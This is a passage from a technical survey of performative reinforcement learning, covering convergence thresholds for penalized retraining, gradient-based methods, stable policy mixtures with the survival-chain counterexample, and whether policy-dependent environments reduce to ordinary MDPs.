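The theorem assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities change by at most ε_r and ε_p per unit change in the occupancy measure. If S is the number of states, retraining converges to a unique stable solution of the penalized problem whenever

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Convergence is fast once the condition holds. With γ = 0.9 and λ at twice the threshold, 31 rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of the stable occupancy measure.

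But the threshold is very high. With two states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.001, λ must exceed about 4,070. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy can earn at most 10 in total. With two actions in each state, the penalty is at least 4,070/2 × 25 ≈ 51,000, even when the visits are spread evenly. A learner with this objective therefore almost ignores the rewards and spreads its visits as evenly as it can.

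The one-state example shows how far the threshold can be from what is necessary. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, penalized retraining follows the rule

θ_{t+1} = 1/2 − 0.02θ_t/λ,

or θ_{t+1} = 0 if this would be negative. It converges from every starting point if λ is above 0.02. The sensitivity of the rewards is also 0.02 here, so the theorem requires λ to exceed 4,800.

| λ | Result of retraining from θ = 0 | Reward per step |
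|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Alternates between 0 and 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 0.04 | Settles at 0.333 | 0.522 |
| 1 | Settles at 0.490 | 0.502 |
| 4,800 | Settles at almost exactly 1/2 | 0.500 |

With λ = 0.04, retraining reaches a better policy than the stable policy of the original problem, but only by luck. The penalty pushes θ from 0 towards 1/2, and the optimal value happens to lie between the two.

Mandal and colleagues also bound the cost of settling for stability. If ε is now the larger of the two sensitivities and A is the number of actions, then for a suitable λ, the shortfall from the performatively optimal value is at most of the order of the larger of

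S^(5/3) A^(1/3) ε^(2/3)/(1 − γ)^(14/3) and εS/(1 − γ)⁴.

The bound approaches zero as the environment's response to the policy approaches zero. In the two-state example with two actions, however, the first expression is about 1,860 before any constant factor, while the values of any two policies can differ by at most 10. They believe a more careful analysis would improve these bounds.

In a version of retraining that needs less computation, the learner takes one gradient step per deployment and then moves to the nearest occupancy measure that is possible in the new environment. The convergence theorem for this version requires ε_p to be below about 0.0000007 with 2 states and γ = 0.9, and raising λ doesn't relax this limit.

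### Seeing the new environment only through the deployed policy

So far, the learner has known the new transition probabilities and rewards exactly. In practice, it has to estimate them from the deployed policy's trajectories, so it again needs a coverage condition.

Mandal and colleagues assume that the data cover the best policy for the current environment. For every state-action pair, the best policy's occupancy is at most B times that of the deployed policy, which collected the data. This is a form of single-policy coverage, because the deployed policy doesn't have to visit pairs that the best policy never visits.

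Suppose that in the robot's original environment, with γ = 0.8, the deployed policy searches when the battery is high and recharges only 1% of the time when it is low. Its occupancy on recharging is then 0.0049. Ignoring the penalty, the best policy's occupancy on recharging is 1/6, so B has to be at least 34. The number of samples in the guarantee grows with B², so it is more than 1,000 times as large as with B = 1.

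When the environment responds, the learner can't check coverage in advance. It chooses a policy based on the policy's occupancy in the old environment, but the data come from the new one, where the same policy may visit different states. Even if the coverage assumption holds, halving the distance to the stable solution takes about 16 times as many samples per round. The theorem also requires λ to be twice as large as with exact knowledge.

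### Retraining in a gridworld

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a gridworld, a simulated grid of cells in which several agents jointly steer one character from a start to a goal. At each step, the learner proposes a direction, and the other agents, called followers, can accept it or override it by majority vote. The penalty is 0.01 for entering an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a slightly worse one and 0.5 for a hazard. A follower receives an extra penalty of 0.05 for intervening.

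The followers are the part of the environment that responds. Each has a slightly different version of the grid, with some cells changed at random. After the learner deploys a policy, the simulation calculates the value of each possible response to it in each follower's version of the grid, then averages these values across followers. It chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(β × its average value).

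The parameter β sets how sharply the followers react. If one of two responses is better by 0.05, they choose it 62% of the time at β = 10 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 200. When β is high, a small change in the learner's policy can therefore reverse their behaviour almost completely.

The experiments used γ = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds of retraining:

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Sharpness β, with λ = 1 | Converged when the followers reacted smoothly, failed at β = 200 |
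| Penalty λ, with β = 10 | Converged only when λ was large enough, and faster as it grew |
| Step size, for one gradient step per round | Converged for small steps, fastest near 1/λ, and diverged for large ones |
| Number of trajectories per round | More trajectories brought the policy closer to the stable one |

The theorem thus identifies the right quantities, but retraining settled with much weaker penalties than the theorem requires. Even with a single state, the theorem would cover λ = 1 only if the rewards' sensitivity were below about 0.000004, so the successful runs were very probably outside its range. The experiments tested whether the policy settled by measuring how much it still changed from round to round. They did not measure how well it performed compared with the optimal policy.

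The failure at β = 200 points to a more general problem. In later work, Mandal notes that limits on sensitivity are hard to verify and don't hold when other agents always choose their best response, because a tiny change in the learner's policy can then make their choice jump. Mandal instead lets the learner draw from a mixture of policies.

### Many states, slow reactions and several learners

The threshold for λ grows at least as fast as S^(3/2), which rules out problems with millions of states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state-action pair by D known features. The rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, with unknown weights that respond to the policy. In a recommender system, for instance, the features might describe the user and the recommended item, and the weights might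 change as users adapt.

Mandal and Radanović apply their penalty to the total amount of each feature that a policy encounters, instead of to every entry of the occupancy measure. Two different occupancy measures can have the same feature totals, and therefore the same penalty, so the dual problem is no longer strongly convex. They instead bound the distance to the stable measure in each round by a combination of the distances in the previous two rounds. When λ is large enough, this combination shrinks and retraining converges. The required λ depends on the number of features and not directly on the number of states.

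However, the proof also assumes that different occupancy measures have clearly different feature totals. If there are two actions and every state is reachable, the set of possible occupancy measures has as many dimensions as there are states, because a policy can vary independently in each state. With fewer features than states, a continuous map from measures to feature totals must give some different measures the same totals. The assumption therefore requires at least as many features as states in this case, which undermines the main advantage of the extension.

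In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the environment adjust gradually to the current policy, much as Brown and colleagues did for predictive models. They study ordinary retraining, a delayed version that keeps each policy in place for several rounds, and a mixed version that also learns from data collected during earlier deployments. The mixed version converges faster to a stable policy.

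An environment can also respond to several learners, as when competing companies deploy recommenders to the same users. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own policy. It proves that a performatively stable equilibrium exists if the environment's sensitivity is limited, and that players who each follow their own policy gradient come close to one at some point during learning.

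### Following the full gradient

All these methods look for stable policies. Two algorithms from 2025 look for the performatively optimal policy instead, by following the gradient of the performative value. With R(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ, the gradient has three parts:

- **Action term:** E[R(τ) × the sum over k of ∇log π(a_k | s_k)]
- **Transition term:** E[R(τ) × the sum over k of ∇log P_π(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k)]
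- **Reward term:** E[the sum over k of γᵏ ∇r_π(s_k, a_k)]

The action term is the ordinary policy gradient. The other two terms account for how the policy makes valuable transitions more likely and raises the rewards themselves, and both are zero in a fixed environment. In the one-state example, the action term is −2εθ per step and the reward term is ε(1 − 2θ). With ε = 0.2, the action term is 0 and the reward term is 0.2 at the stable policy, so the learner gains by moving away from it. At θ = 1/4, the terms are −0.1 and 0.1, so they cancel.

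*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) estimates all three terms from trajectories. This requires the learner to know how the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy's parameters. In the case the paper works out in detail, the rewards are linear in these parameters and the transition probabilities follow a specific exponential formula.

Their formula also needs a correction. As printed, it multiplies the transition term by the advantage of the chosen action, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage doesn't depend on the next state, and changes in the probabilities of the possible next states must sum to zero, so the term would always average to zero. Their algorithm avoids this by using the return of the sampled trajectory, which does depend on the next state.

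Basu and colleagues prove that, with enough iterations, the algorithm finds a policy whose value falls short of the optimum by at most a fixed remainder plus an arbitrarily small error. The remainder is on the order of C/(1 − γ)² in general, where C is a coverage number of at least 1, and 1/(1 − γ) in their special case. But if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the values of any two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ). The remainder can therefore be as large as the whole range of values, so the theorem doesn't establish that the algorithm gets close to an optimal policy. The general bound becomes informative when the environment responds very weakly, but stable policies are then nearly optimal as well.

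The experiment compared the algorithm with two retraining methods on an 8-by-8 version of the gridworld, using one follower and 20 runs of 1,000 rounds. The algorithm reached an average return of about 18, while the retraining methods stayed close to their starting level near 0. But every reward in the description of the grid is negative, so under that description no policy could have a positive return. The scores must include something the description leaves out, so they are weak evidence that the algorithm steers the character better.

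### Measuring the gradient by deploying policies

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, measure the slope of the performative value without modelling the environment's response. Their learner deploys slightly different policies, as the bank could do with its models, and compares the rewards, so the measured slope includes all three terms. In the one-state example with ε = 0.2, deploying θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.3 gives the same reward, 0.524, so the learner can infer that the slope is zero at θ = 1/4 without knowing ε.

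The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It draws many random directions that keep the action probabilities in each state adding up to 1.
2. It moves the current policy slightly forwards and backwards along each direction, deploys both versions, and averages the measured slopes into an estimate of the gradient.
3. In each state, it finds the action with the highest estimated gradient and shifts some probability towards it, while keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

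A search of this kind could get stuck at a policy that is far from optimal but that no small change improves. To rule this out, Chen and Huang add an entropy bonus of −λ log π(a | s) to each step's reward, which favours more random policies. They prove that if the bonus is strong enough compared with the environment's response, any policy that no small change improves is optimal for the reward and bonus combined. They also assume that the response is smooth and that every policy visits every state often enough.

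In some cases no bonus is large enough to satisfy the theorem's condition. Consider an example with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and an environment that responds linearly to the policy, where every policy spends half its discounted time in each state. This is the most favourable case for the theorem. If the sensitivity of the transition probabilities to the policy is 0.001, no value of λ satisfies the condition. If both sensitivities are 0.0001, λ has to be at least 1.14. The bonus can then add 0.79 per step for choosing actions at random, while the rewards lie between 0 and 1. A bonus of this size would also move the best policy in the one-state example from θ = 0.25 to about 0.46, so the optimal policy for the combined objective may be far from the one that earns the most reward.

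Chen and Huang prove that, under these conditions, the algorithm gets within any chosen distance of the optimal combined value. In a simulation, it reached higher performative values than retraining, with and without the bonus. But it needs many deployments. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many policy evaluations, and reaching an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 10,000 evaluations, before constant factors. If each evaluation required a week of real use, 10,000 of them would take about 190 years.

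The algorithm is inefficient partly because it uses each deployment only to score one policy, as a bandit learner does when it treats a whole model as one action.

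## Stability guarantees that fail once there are several steps

Retraining settles only under strong assumptions, for both predictive models and policies. Farina and Perdomo remove every assumption about how the population reacts to a predictive model by letting the learner randomize over models. Mandal asks whether randomizing over policies does the same for reinforcement learning, which gives a formal test of whether performative prediction and reinforcement learning behave alike. In general, randomizing over policies does not remove these assumptions, but it does if each episode involves a single decision or if only the rewards respond to the policy.

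### Stable mixtures of models

As in the earlier example of a sudden reaction, no single model is stable if Y drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the deployed θ exceeds 1/2. With the loss (Y − θ)², retraining on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1. If the learner instead refits to all the outcomes so far, each new θ is their average. Starting from 0, it deploys 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. The models approach 1/2 while the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0. On such data no fixed model has a lower average loss than 1/4, and the average loss of the deployed models approaches 1/4 too.

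The deployed models are therefore stable as a group. A mixture of models is a probability distribution μ from which the learner draws one model for each deployment, and people respond to the model drawn. Farina and Perdomo call μ performatively stable up to a gap g if, for every fixed model θ′,

average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average of Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + g,

where both averages are over models θ drawn from μ. If μ always draws the same model, this is the original definition of stability.

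The theorem links this definition to regret. In round t the learner deploys θ_t and sees a data point z_t drawn from D(θ_t). Its regret after T rounds is

Regret_T = the sum of ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − the lowest sum of ℓ(z_t; θ) for any fixed θ.

Jagadeesan and colleagues measured regret against the performative risk that another model would have had. Regret_T instead compares losses only on the data that actually occurred. With a no-regret algorithm, Regret_T grows more slowly than T even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing θ_t.

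Suppose the loss is bounded and a deterministic no-regret algorithm chooses the models θ_1, …, θ_T. Let μ be the mixture that gives these models equal weight. By the theorem, μ is performatively stable in expectation over the samples, up to a gap of Regret_T/T, whatever the distribution map. The expectation covers both running the algorithm and then drawing one of its models. Farina and Perdomo prove a similar high-probability bound for the mixture from a single run. This bound also requires the loss to be Lipschitz in θ and adds a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

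### Why the population can react in any way

The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed model θ*. Let a_t = ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ*), the amount by which the deployed model did worse than θ* on the sampled point. Let A_t be the average of this difference over D(θ_t). The mixture's excess loss compared with θ* is the average of A_1, …, A_T.

Since the algorithm is deterministic, the earlier samples determine θ_t, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t). The expected value of a_t given those samples is therefore A_t. This makes the differences A_t − a_t a martingale difference sequence, so the average of the A_t equals the average of the a_t in expectation. The average of the a_t is at most Regret_T/T by the definition of regret, so the same bound holds for the average of the A_t in expectation. The argument works for every θ*, which proves the theorem.

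The no-regret guarantee holds even against an adversary that reacts to θ_t, so it covers any population's reaction to the model. The proof therefore doesn't need to compare D(θ) with D(φ) for two different models. The older convergence proof relied on that comparison, so it needed a limit on how sensitive the distribution is to the model.

### Which losses the theorem covers

The theorem is useful only if a no-regret algorithm exists for the loss. If the loss is convex with gradients of length at most G, and the permitted parameters form a convex set of diameter at most W, then taking one gradient step after each deployment gives a gap of at most 1.5GW/√T. If the loss is also m-strongly convex, refitting to all past data gives a gap of at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2mT). For the coin, with θ between −1/2 and 1/2, both G and m equal 2, so the gap is at most (1 + ln T)/T. After 100 deployments with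 a single toss each, the gap is at most 0.056, however the forecast affects the coin.

Stability guarantees can fail when the loss isn't convex. In their follow-up paper on reducing the number of deployments, Farina and Perdomo consider models θ between 0 and 1, with an outcome z that always equals the deployed θ and a loss of 1 − (z − θ)². Every deployed model has a loss of 1. On the data that θ produces, the models 0 and 1 have losses of 1 − θ² and 1 − (1 − θ)², which average at most 3/4. For any mixture of models, at least one of these two therefore has an expected loss at least 1/4 lower than the mixture's, so no mixture is even approximately stable.

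The follow-up also gives a second proof that stable mixtures exist, which makes the role of convexity clearer. If someone names the rival model θ′ first, the learner can match it by deploying θ′. Sion's minimax theorem then implies that the learner can do about as well when it must commit to a mixture first, but the theorem requires the loss to be convex in θ′.

A no-regret algorithm may have to deploy many models, because halving the gap takes four times as many rounds in the general convex case. The follow-up's algorithm uses the average gradient from each deployment to rule out part of the remaining parameter space. For a model with d parameters, it reaches a gap of g in roughly d log(1/g) deployments. If εβ/m is at most 1, the average of the models in the resulting mixture is itself stable up to the same gap, so the new guarantee also covers the older setting.

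### Global and local stability

Mandal carries the definition over to policies. The learner draws a policy π from a mixture μ at the start of each episode, and the environment becomes M(π). The global gap is

the highest value, over all policies π′, of [average of V(π′, M(π)) − average of V(π, M(π))].

A mixture is globally stable if this gap is zero, meaning no fixed policy would have done better in the environments the mixture produces.

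Local stability requires only that no policy offers a first-order improvement. Let Q_π(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, in the environment M(π). Let d_π(s) be the occupancy of state s under π. The local gap is

The expression is 1/(1 − γ) times the maximum, over all π′, of the average of Σ_{s,a} d_π(s) (π′(a | s) − π(a | s)) Q_π(s, a).

The global gap has the same form but weights each state by how often π′ would visit it. The local gap weights states by how often the deployed policy π visits them, so it leaves out any gain from π′ reaching better states, and it measures the effect of a change in one state as if π still chose every later action.

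Researchers in performative prediction also settle for a weaker guarantee when the loss isn't convex. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) looks for models at which the gradient of the loss is close to zero when the model's own data is held fixed. Retraining follows this gradient term. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that without convexity a learner can't expect to reach an exactly stable model. Mandal proves that local stability for a single policy is the same gradient condition, adapted to the set of permitted policies.

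When the loss is convex, checking only first-order improvements is enough, because a convex loss never falls below its tangents. A rival model therefore can't gain more than the first-order estimate predicts. In reinforcement learning with several steps, a rival can gain more than that, so a first-order check can miss improvements.

### The survival chain

The AI model Fable 5 constructed Mandal's counterexample, the survival chain. In its simplest informative version, an agent must survive two stages, choosing action 1 or action 2 at each. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 always fails. In environment B, action 2 is safe and action 1 always fails. After a failure, the agent earns nothing. If it survives both stages, it earns 1 per step from then on. When a policy is deployed, the environment becomes whichever of A and B the policy is less likely to survive, or A if there is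 a tie.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of choosing action 1 at the two stages. The agent survives with probability p₁p₂ in A and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) in B. The smaller of these is at most 1/4, which the agent achieves by setting p₁ = p₂ = 1/2.

Now take a mixture of two nearly uniform policies. One has p₁ = p₂ = 0.501 and so produces environment B, and the other has p₁ = p₂ = 0.499 and produces A. Each survives with probability 0.249. If the learner draws them equally often, the two environments are equally likely, and rival policies would fare as follows:

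| Rival policy | Survival in A | Survival in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose evenly at both stages | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Action 1, then choose evenly | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Changing one stage alone does not improve the chance of survival, but changing both together doubles it. For a rival with p₁ = 1/2 + a and p₂ = 1/2 + b, the average chance of survival is 1/4 + ab. Raising both probabilities by 0.01 therefore adds 0.0001, while raising both by 1/2 adds 1/4. In survival probability, the local gap of this mixture is about 0.001 and approaches zero as the two policies approach even choice, while the global gap is 0.251.

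Every other mixture has the same problem. In either environment, one of the two constant policies always survives and the other always fails, so their survival probabilities average 1/2. The deployed policy survives with probability at most 1/4, so over the whole mixture at least one constant policy survives with probability at least 1/4 higher. With γ = 0.9, survival is worth 8.1, so every mixture has a global gap of at least 2.0.

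The gap disappears when there is only one stage. A rival that chooses action 1 with probability p survives with probability p in A and 1 − p in B, so its average is 1/2 whatever p is. The nearly uniform mixture also survives with probability close to 1/2. Choosing evenly in a single stage is the same as tossing a fair coin to pick one of the two constant policies. Over two stages, an agent that chooses evenly and independently at each stage picks different actions half the time, and one of those actions is fatal.

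Longer chains make the gap larger, and the gap remains even when the unsafe action isn't always fatal. If that action fails only 10% of the time, every mixture in a ten-stage chain has a global gap of at least 7.6 percentage points of survival.

A policy that always fails can also be locally stable. For example, a learner that always deploys action 2 produces environment A and always fails. Changing the action at only one stage leaves the other stage fatal, so there is no first-order improvement and the policy is exactly locally stable. Always choosing action 1 would guarantee survival in the same environment. The failing policy would also be locally stable if the environment were permanently A, so performativity does not cause this failure. It resembles the coverage problem in off-policy learning, since the policy never reaches the second stage.

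But a large global gap doesn't mean the learner is performing badly. Always choosing action 1 looks twice as good as the nearly uniform mixture, but deploying it would produce environment B, where it always fails. Choosing evenly is performatively optimal because no deployed policy survives with probability above 1/4.

### What Mandal's algorithms achieve

For local stability, Mandal uses a version of Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm. It starts with all actions equally likely in every state. After deploying π, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η d_π(s) Q_π(s, a)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The factor d_π(s) makes the algorithm's regret match the local gap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are S states and A actions, the equal-weight mixture of the first T policies has a local gap of at most

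1/(1 − γ)² × √(S ln A/(2T)).

This holds for any environment map, even a discontinuous one. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, it takes about 35,000 deployments to guarantee a local gap of at most 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible value.

A version that learns from samples has the same 1/√T rate, but it assumes the learner can start trajectories from any state and action. This is easy in a simulator, but a recommender system can't put a real user into an arbitrary state.

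For global stability, Mandal adds an assumption called bounded transition range. There must be fixed transition probabilities P̄ such that, for every policy, state and action, the absolute differences between P_π and P̄ add up to at most ε_P. Within this range the transitions can jump, which the sensitivity condition of Mandal and colleagues ruled out, and the rewards can respond in any way. Running Hedge without the factor d_π(s) then gives a global gap of at most

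1/(1 − γ)² × √(ln A/(2T)) + γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

In each state, Hedge has low regret against any fixed choice of action. The proof combines these regrets by weighting each state by how often the rival policy visits it. If the transitions never changed, these weights would be the same in every round, and the regrets would add up. When the transitions change, the weights vary by at most γε_P/(1 − γ), which produces the second term.

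That term doesn't shrink with more deployments. With γ = 0.9 it equals 900ε_P, while no policy can earn more than 10. The guarantee is therefore informative only if ε_P is below about 0.011, which means the policy can shift only about half a percentage point of probability for each state and action. If only the rewards respond to the policy, ε_P is zero and the global gap vanishes as T grows.

Earlier work on adversarial MDPs found the same pattern. Jin (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, explains that learners can keep regret to about √T when an adversary chooses the losses and the transitions stay fixed, but adversarial transitions make no-regret learning impossible. Jin's algorithm has regret of about √T plus a measure of how adversarial the transitions are over all rounds. If the transitions are equally adversarial in every round,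 this measure grows in proportion to T, so the average regret also has a floor.

*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) proves regret bounds for adversarial transitions, but its adversary is oblivious, meaning it doesn't react to the learner's choices. Against an oblivious adversary in the survival chain, a learner could toss a coin before each episode to choose between the two constant policies, and it would survive half the time. An environment that responds to the chosen policy would make both fail.

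### Whether the floor is permanent

Mandal also proves a lower bound on the global gap and describes the floor as unavoidable. The example has one decision among K actions, where K is at least 20. Every action succeeds with probability 1/2 except for one hidden action. The hidden action succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε_P/2 if the policy chooses it less than half the time, and 1/2 − ε_P/2 otherwise. If the learner sees at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories in total, then for some choice of the hidden action its expected global gap is at least

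γε_P/(8(1 − γ)).

With K = 20, ε_P = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the lower bound on the gap is 0.11, and it applies only up to 83 trajectories. A learner with more data can find the hidden action. Because there is only one decision, local and global stability coincide, so Mandal's algorithm for local stability eventually brings the gap to zero. The bound therefore shows how much data the learner needs, not that some gap always remains.

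The survival chain establishes a floor on the gap, because its gap remains even if the learner knows both environments perfectly. In the two-stage chain, the smallest possible global gap is at least γ²ε_P²/(4(1 − γ)), which shrinks with the square of ε_P. Longer chains give larger values. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the ten-stage chain has a permanent gap of at least 0.004, whereas Mandal's upper bound approaches 9. The true floor could be anywhere between these two values.

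### Several learners

Both guarantees extend to several learners that share an environment. Farina and Perdomo show that if every predictor runs a no-regret algorithm, the joint mixture of their models is stable, however strongly the models affect one another's data. Mandal proves the corresponding result for policies, but only for local stability.

Mandal then separates local from global stability in a fixed two-player game, where a second player decides which action is unsafe at each stage. If this player tosses a coin before each episode to pick one action that is unsafe at both stages, and the first player chooses evenly between the actions, neither has a first-order improvement. The first player would still gain by always choosing action 1, so this pair of strategies is not globally stable. Unlike the survival chain, however, this game has a globally stable pair. If the second player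 instead tosses a new coin at each stage, every policy of the first player survives with probability 1/4, and neither player can gain by changing.

### Convexity as the dividing line

Farina and Perdomo's theorem becomes false if one replaces models with policies and losses with negated values. The survival chain is a counterexample because it has no globally stable mixture, so more data or a better algorithm wouldn't help.

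The guarantees fail because the problem isn't convex, however, and that can happen in performative prediction too. Farina and Perdomo's counterexample involves only a single prediction. A neural network's loss is also generally not convex in its weights, even if it is convex in the network's predictions, so the theorem doesn't cover training such a network directly.

The survival chain is a performative prediction problem if we treat the policy as the model, a trajectory as the data point and the negative reweighted return as the loss. With a single decision, the weight π′(a | s)/π(a | s) is linear in the rival policy π′, so the loss is convex, and the theorem applies if the deployed policies give every action at least some minimum probability. With two decisions, the weight contains the product of two of the rival's probabilities, and the loss is no longer convex. The dividing line is therefore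 between convex and nonconvex problems, and the general definition of performative prediction includes both.

Nonconvexity is harder to avoid in reinforcement learning. A bank can keep its problem convex by choosing a linear model and the squared loss, but even the simplest policy with two decisions involves a product of probabilities. Switching to occupancy measures avoids the product, but this helps only if the transitions, and therefore the set of possible measures, stay fixed.

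The result also depends on how much memory a policy has. Mandal's policies use only the current stage. Suppose instead the agent can remember its first action and always repeats it. If it is equally likely to start with either action, it survives with probability 1/2 in both environments, and no other policy does better on average when the environments are equally likely. A mixture of two such policies, one slightly more likely to start with action 1 and the other with action 2, keeps the environments equally likely and has a global gap close to zero.

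In long problems, this kind of memory greatly increases the number of episodes needed for learning. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a result on fully adversarial MDPs in which the best achievable regret against policies with memory grows roughly as √((SA)^H K), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, reducing average regret per episode to 0.1 would take about 10¹⁵ episodes, ignoring constant factors.

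## Whether a larger state turns policy dependence back into ordinary reinforcement learning

Chen and Huang describe ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case of performative reinforcement learning in which transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed. Conversely, one can argue that a policy-dependent environment is an ordinary MDP with part of its state left out. People can react only to what they know about a policy, which they learn from its past actions or from a published description. If a designer includes that knowledge in the state, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, as in any MDP.

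### Drivers who learn from experience

Self-driving cars fit this argument. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymo's driverless cars at stop signs even when it is their turn, because she knows they will stop. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar case as its main example. Suppose a company randomly has its cars drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which day is which. Careful driving would probably do better in this trial, because it prevents accidents and people treat the cars the same way every day. But if the company then made its cars careful all the time, drivers would find out and start cutting in, so trips would take longer than they did on careful days in the trial.

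Suppose that at each encounter a car either yields or insists on its right of way, and that drivers expect it to insist with probability f. Insisting earns 10f, because drivers cut in less when they expect the car to insist. Yielding earns 10f + 5, because it is safer whatever drivers expect. In a trial where cars insist half the time, f is 0.5, so insisting earns 5 and yielding earns 10. But once drivers' expectations adjust, cars that always yield earn 5, since f falls to 0, while cars that always insist earn 10, since f rises to 1.

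Now make f part of the state. Suppose each encounter moves f a fraction k of the way towards 1 if the car insisted, and towards 0 if it yielded. This is an ordinary MDP. Compared with yielding, insisting costs 5 now and makes f higher by k at the next encounter, an advantage that then fades by a factor of 1 − k each time. With discount factor γ, the later gain is

10kγ/(1 − γ(1 − k)).

This is more than 5 exactly when γ exceeds 1/(1 + k). If k is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, so an agent with γ = 0.9 will learn to insist without any special theory of policy-dependent environments.

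The argument also requires drivers to respond to actions they have seen or heard about, not directly to the current policy. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars, long known for extreme caution, began to drive more assertively in San Francisco. A driver who hasn't noticed such a change will keep cutting in, so the new policy affects that driver only after they learn of the cars' new behavior.

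### What the added state costs

The car can't observe f, but this objection doesn't refute the argument. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) treats a person's strategy as a hidden parameter of an MDP. The strategy stays the same during an interaction but changes between interactions, by rules that the robot can't see and that may change without warning. An MDP with a hidden state is called a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Reinforcement learning has methods for POMDPs, though the agent has to infer the missing part of the state.

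*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) proposes a way to enlarge the state. The robot learns to predict its partner's next strategy from their last interaction, and its policy uses the prediction as an input. This works when one interaction reveals a lot about the partner's strategy. But one driver's choice to cut in or not reveals very little about a reputation that many drivers formed over many encounters.

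Reputation may also change slowly. If k is 0.01, insisting is better than yielding only when γ exceeds 0.990, an expected horizon of more than 101 encounters. An agent with γ = 0.9 would solve the enlarged MDP correctly by always yielding, even though always insisting brings twice as much reward once drivers have adjusted. The larger state therefore changes the problem slightly, because the agent now has to account for the reward it loses while building a reputation.

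Slow change also slows learning. A company's cars may have thousands of encounters a day, but all under nearly the same reputation, so the company learns little about how other reputations would affect its results. Rank and colleagues bound the number of retraining rounds needed when each new environment depends partly on the previous one. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a strong enough penalty, the bound for coming within 0.01 of the stable solution is 153 rounds if the dependence on the previous environment is 0.9, and 1,560 rounds if it is 0.99. With weekly deployments, that is about 3 years and 30 years, respectively.

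If people learn only from past actions, a designer could avoid guessing what they remember by putting the whole history of actions into the state. But a complete history never repeats, so the agent could never try two actions in the same state. The designer therefore needs a short summary such as f, and has to assume that it leaves out nothing important.

These difficulties limit the usefulness of the enlarged MDP, but they don't show that it is impossible to construct.

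### Applicants who read the rule

If the bank publishes the weights its scoring rule gives to each feature, applicants can change their records before the rule has scored anyone, when there are no past actions for them to learn from.

The designer can add the published weights to the state, but in an MDP the agent influences the state only through its actions. Publishing a rule therefore has to be an action, as in the earlier translation, where a whole model is one action. The bank's problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning over complete rules, with all the drawbacks of trying them one by one.

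The bank also has to use the rule it publishes. If publishing a rule and scoring an applicant are separate actions, the best policy in the enlarged MDP may be to publish one rule and use another. In the driving example, a company could announce that its cars always insist and then let them yield. As long as drivers believed the announcement, the company would earn 15 per encounter, more than any policy can earn when drivers know the true policy. An ordinary MDP allows this deception, but performative optimality excludes it because each policy is evaluated on the response to that same policy.

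### Newcomb's problem

In some environments, the response doesn't go through actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

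In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p:

| Action | Reward if the opaque box is empty | Reward if it is full | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Two-box | 5 | 15 | 10p + 5 |

These are the payoffs of the driving example, with p in place of f. Under any given policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But the policy as a whole earns 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, so the optimal policy is to always one-box.

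Adding the contents of the opaque box to the state doesn't produce an ordinary MDP, because the probability of starting with a full box still depends on the policy. Adding the policy itself to the state does produce one, but only if choosing a policy counts as the action, as it does with the published scoring rule.

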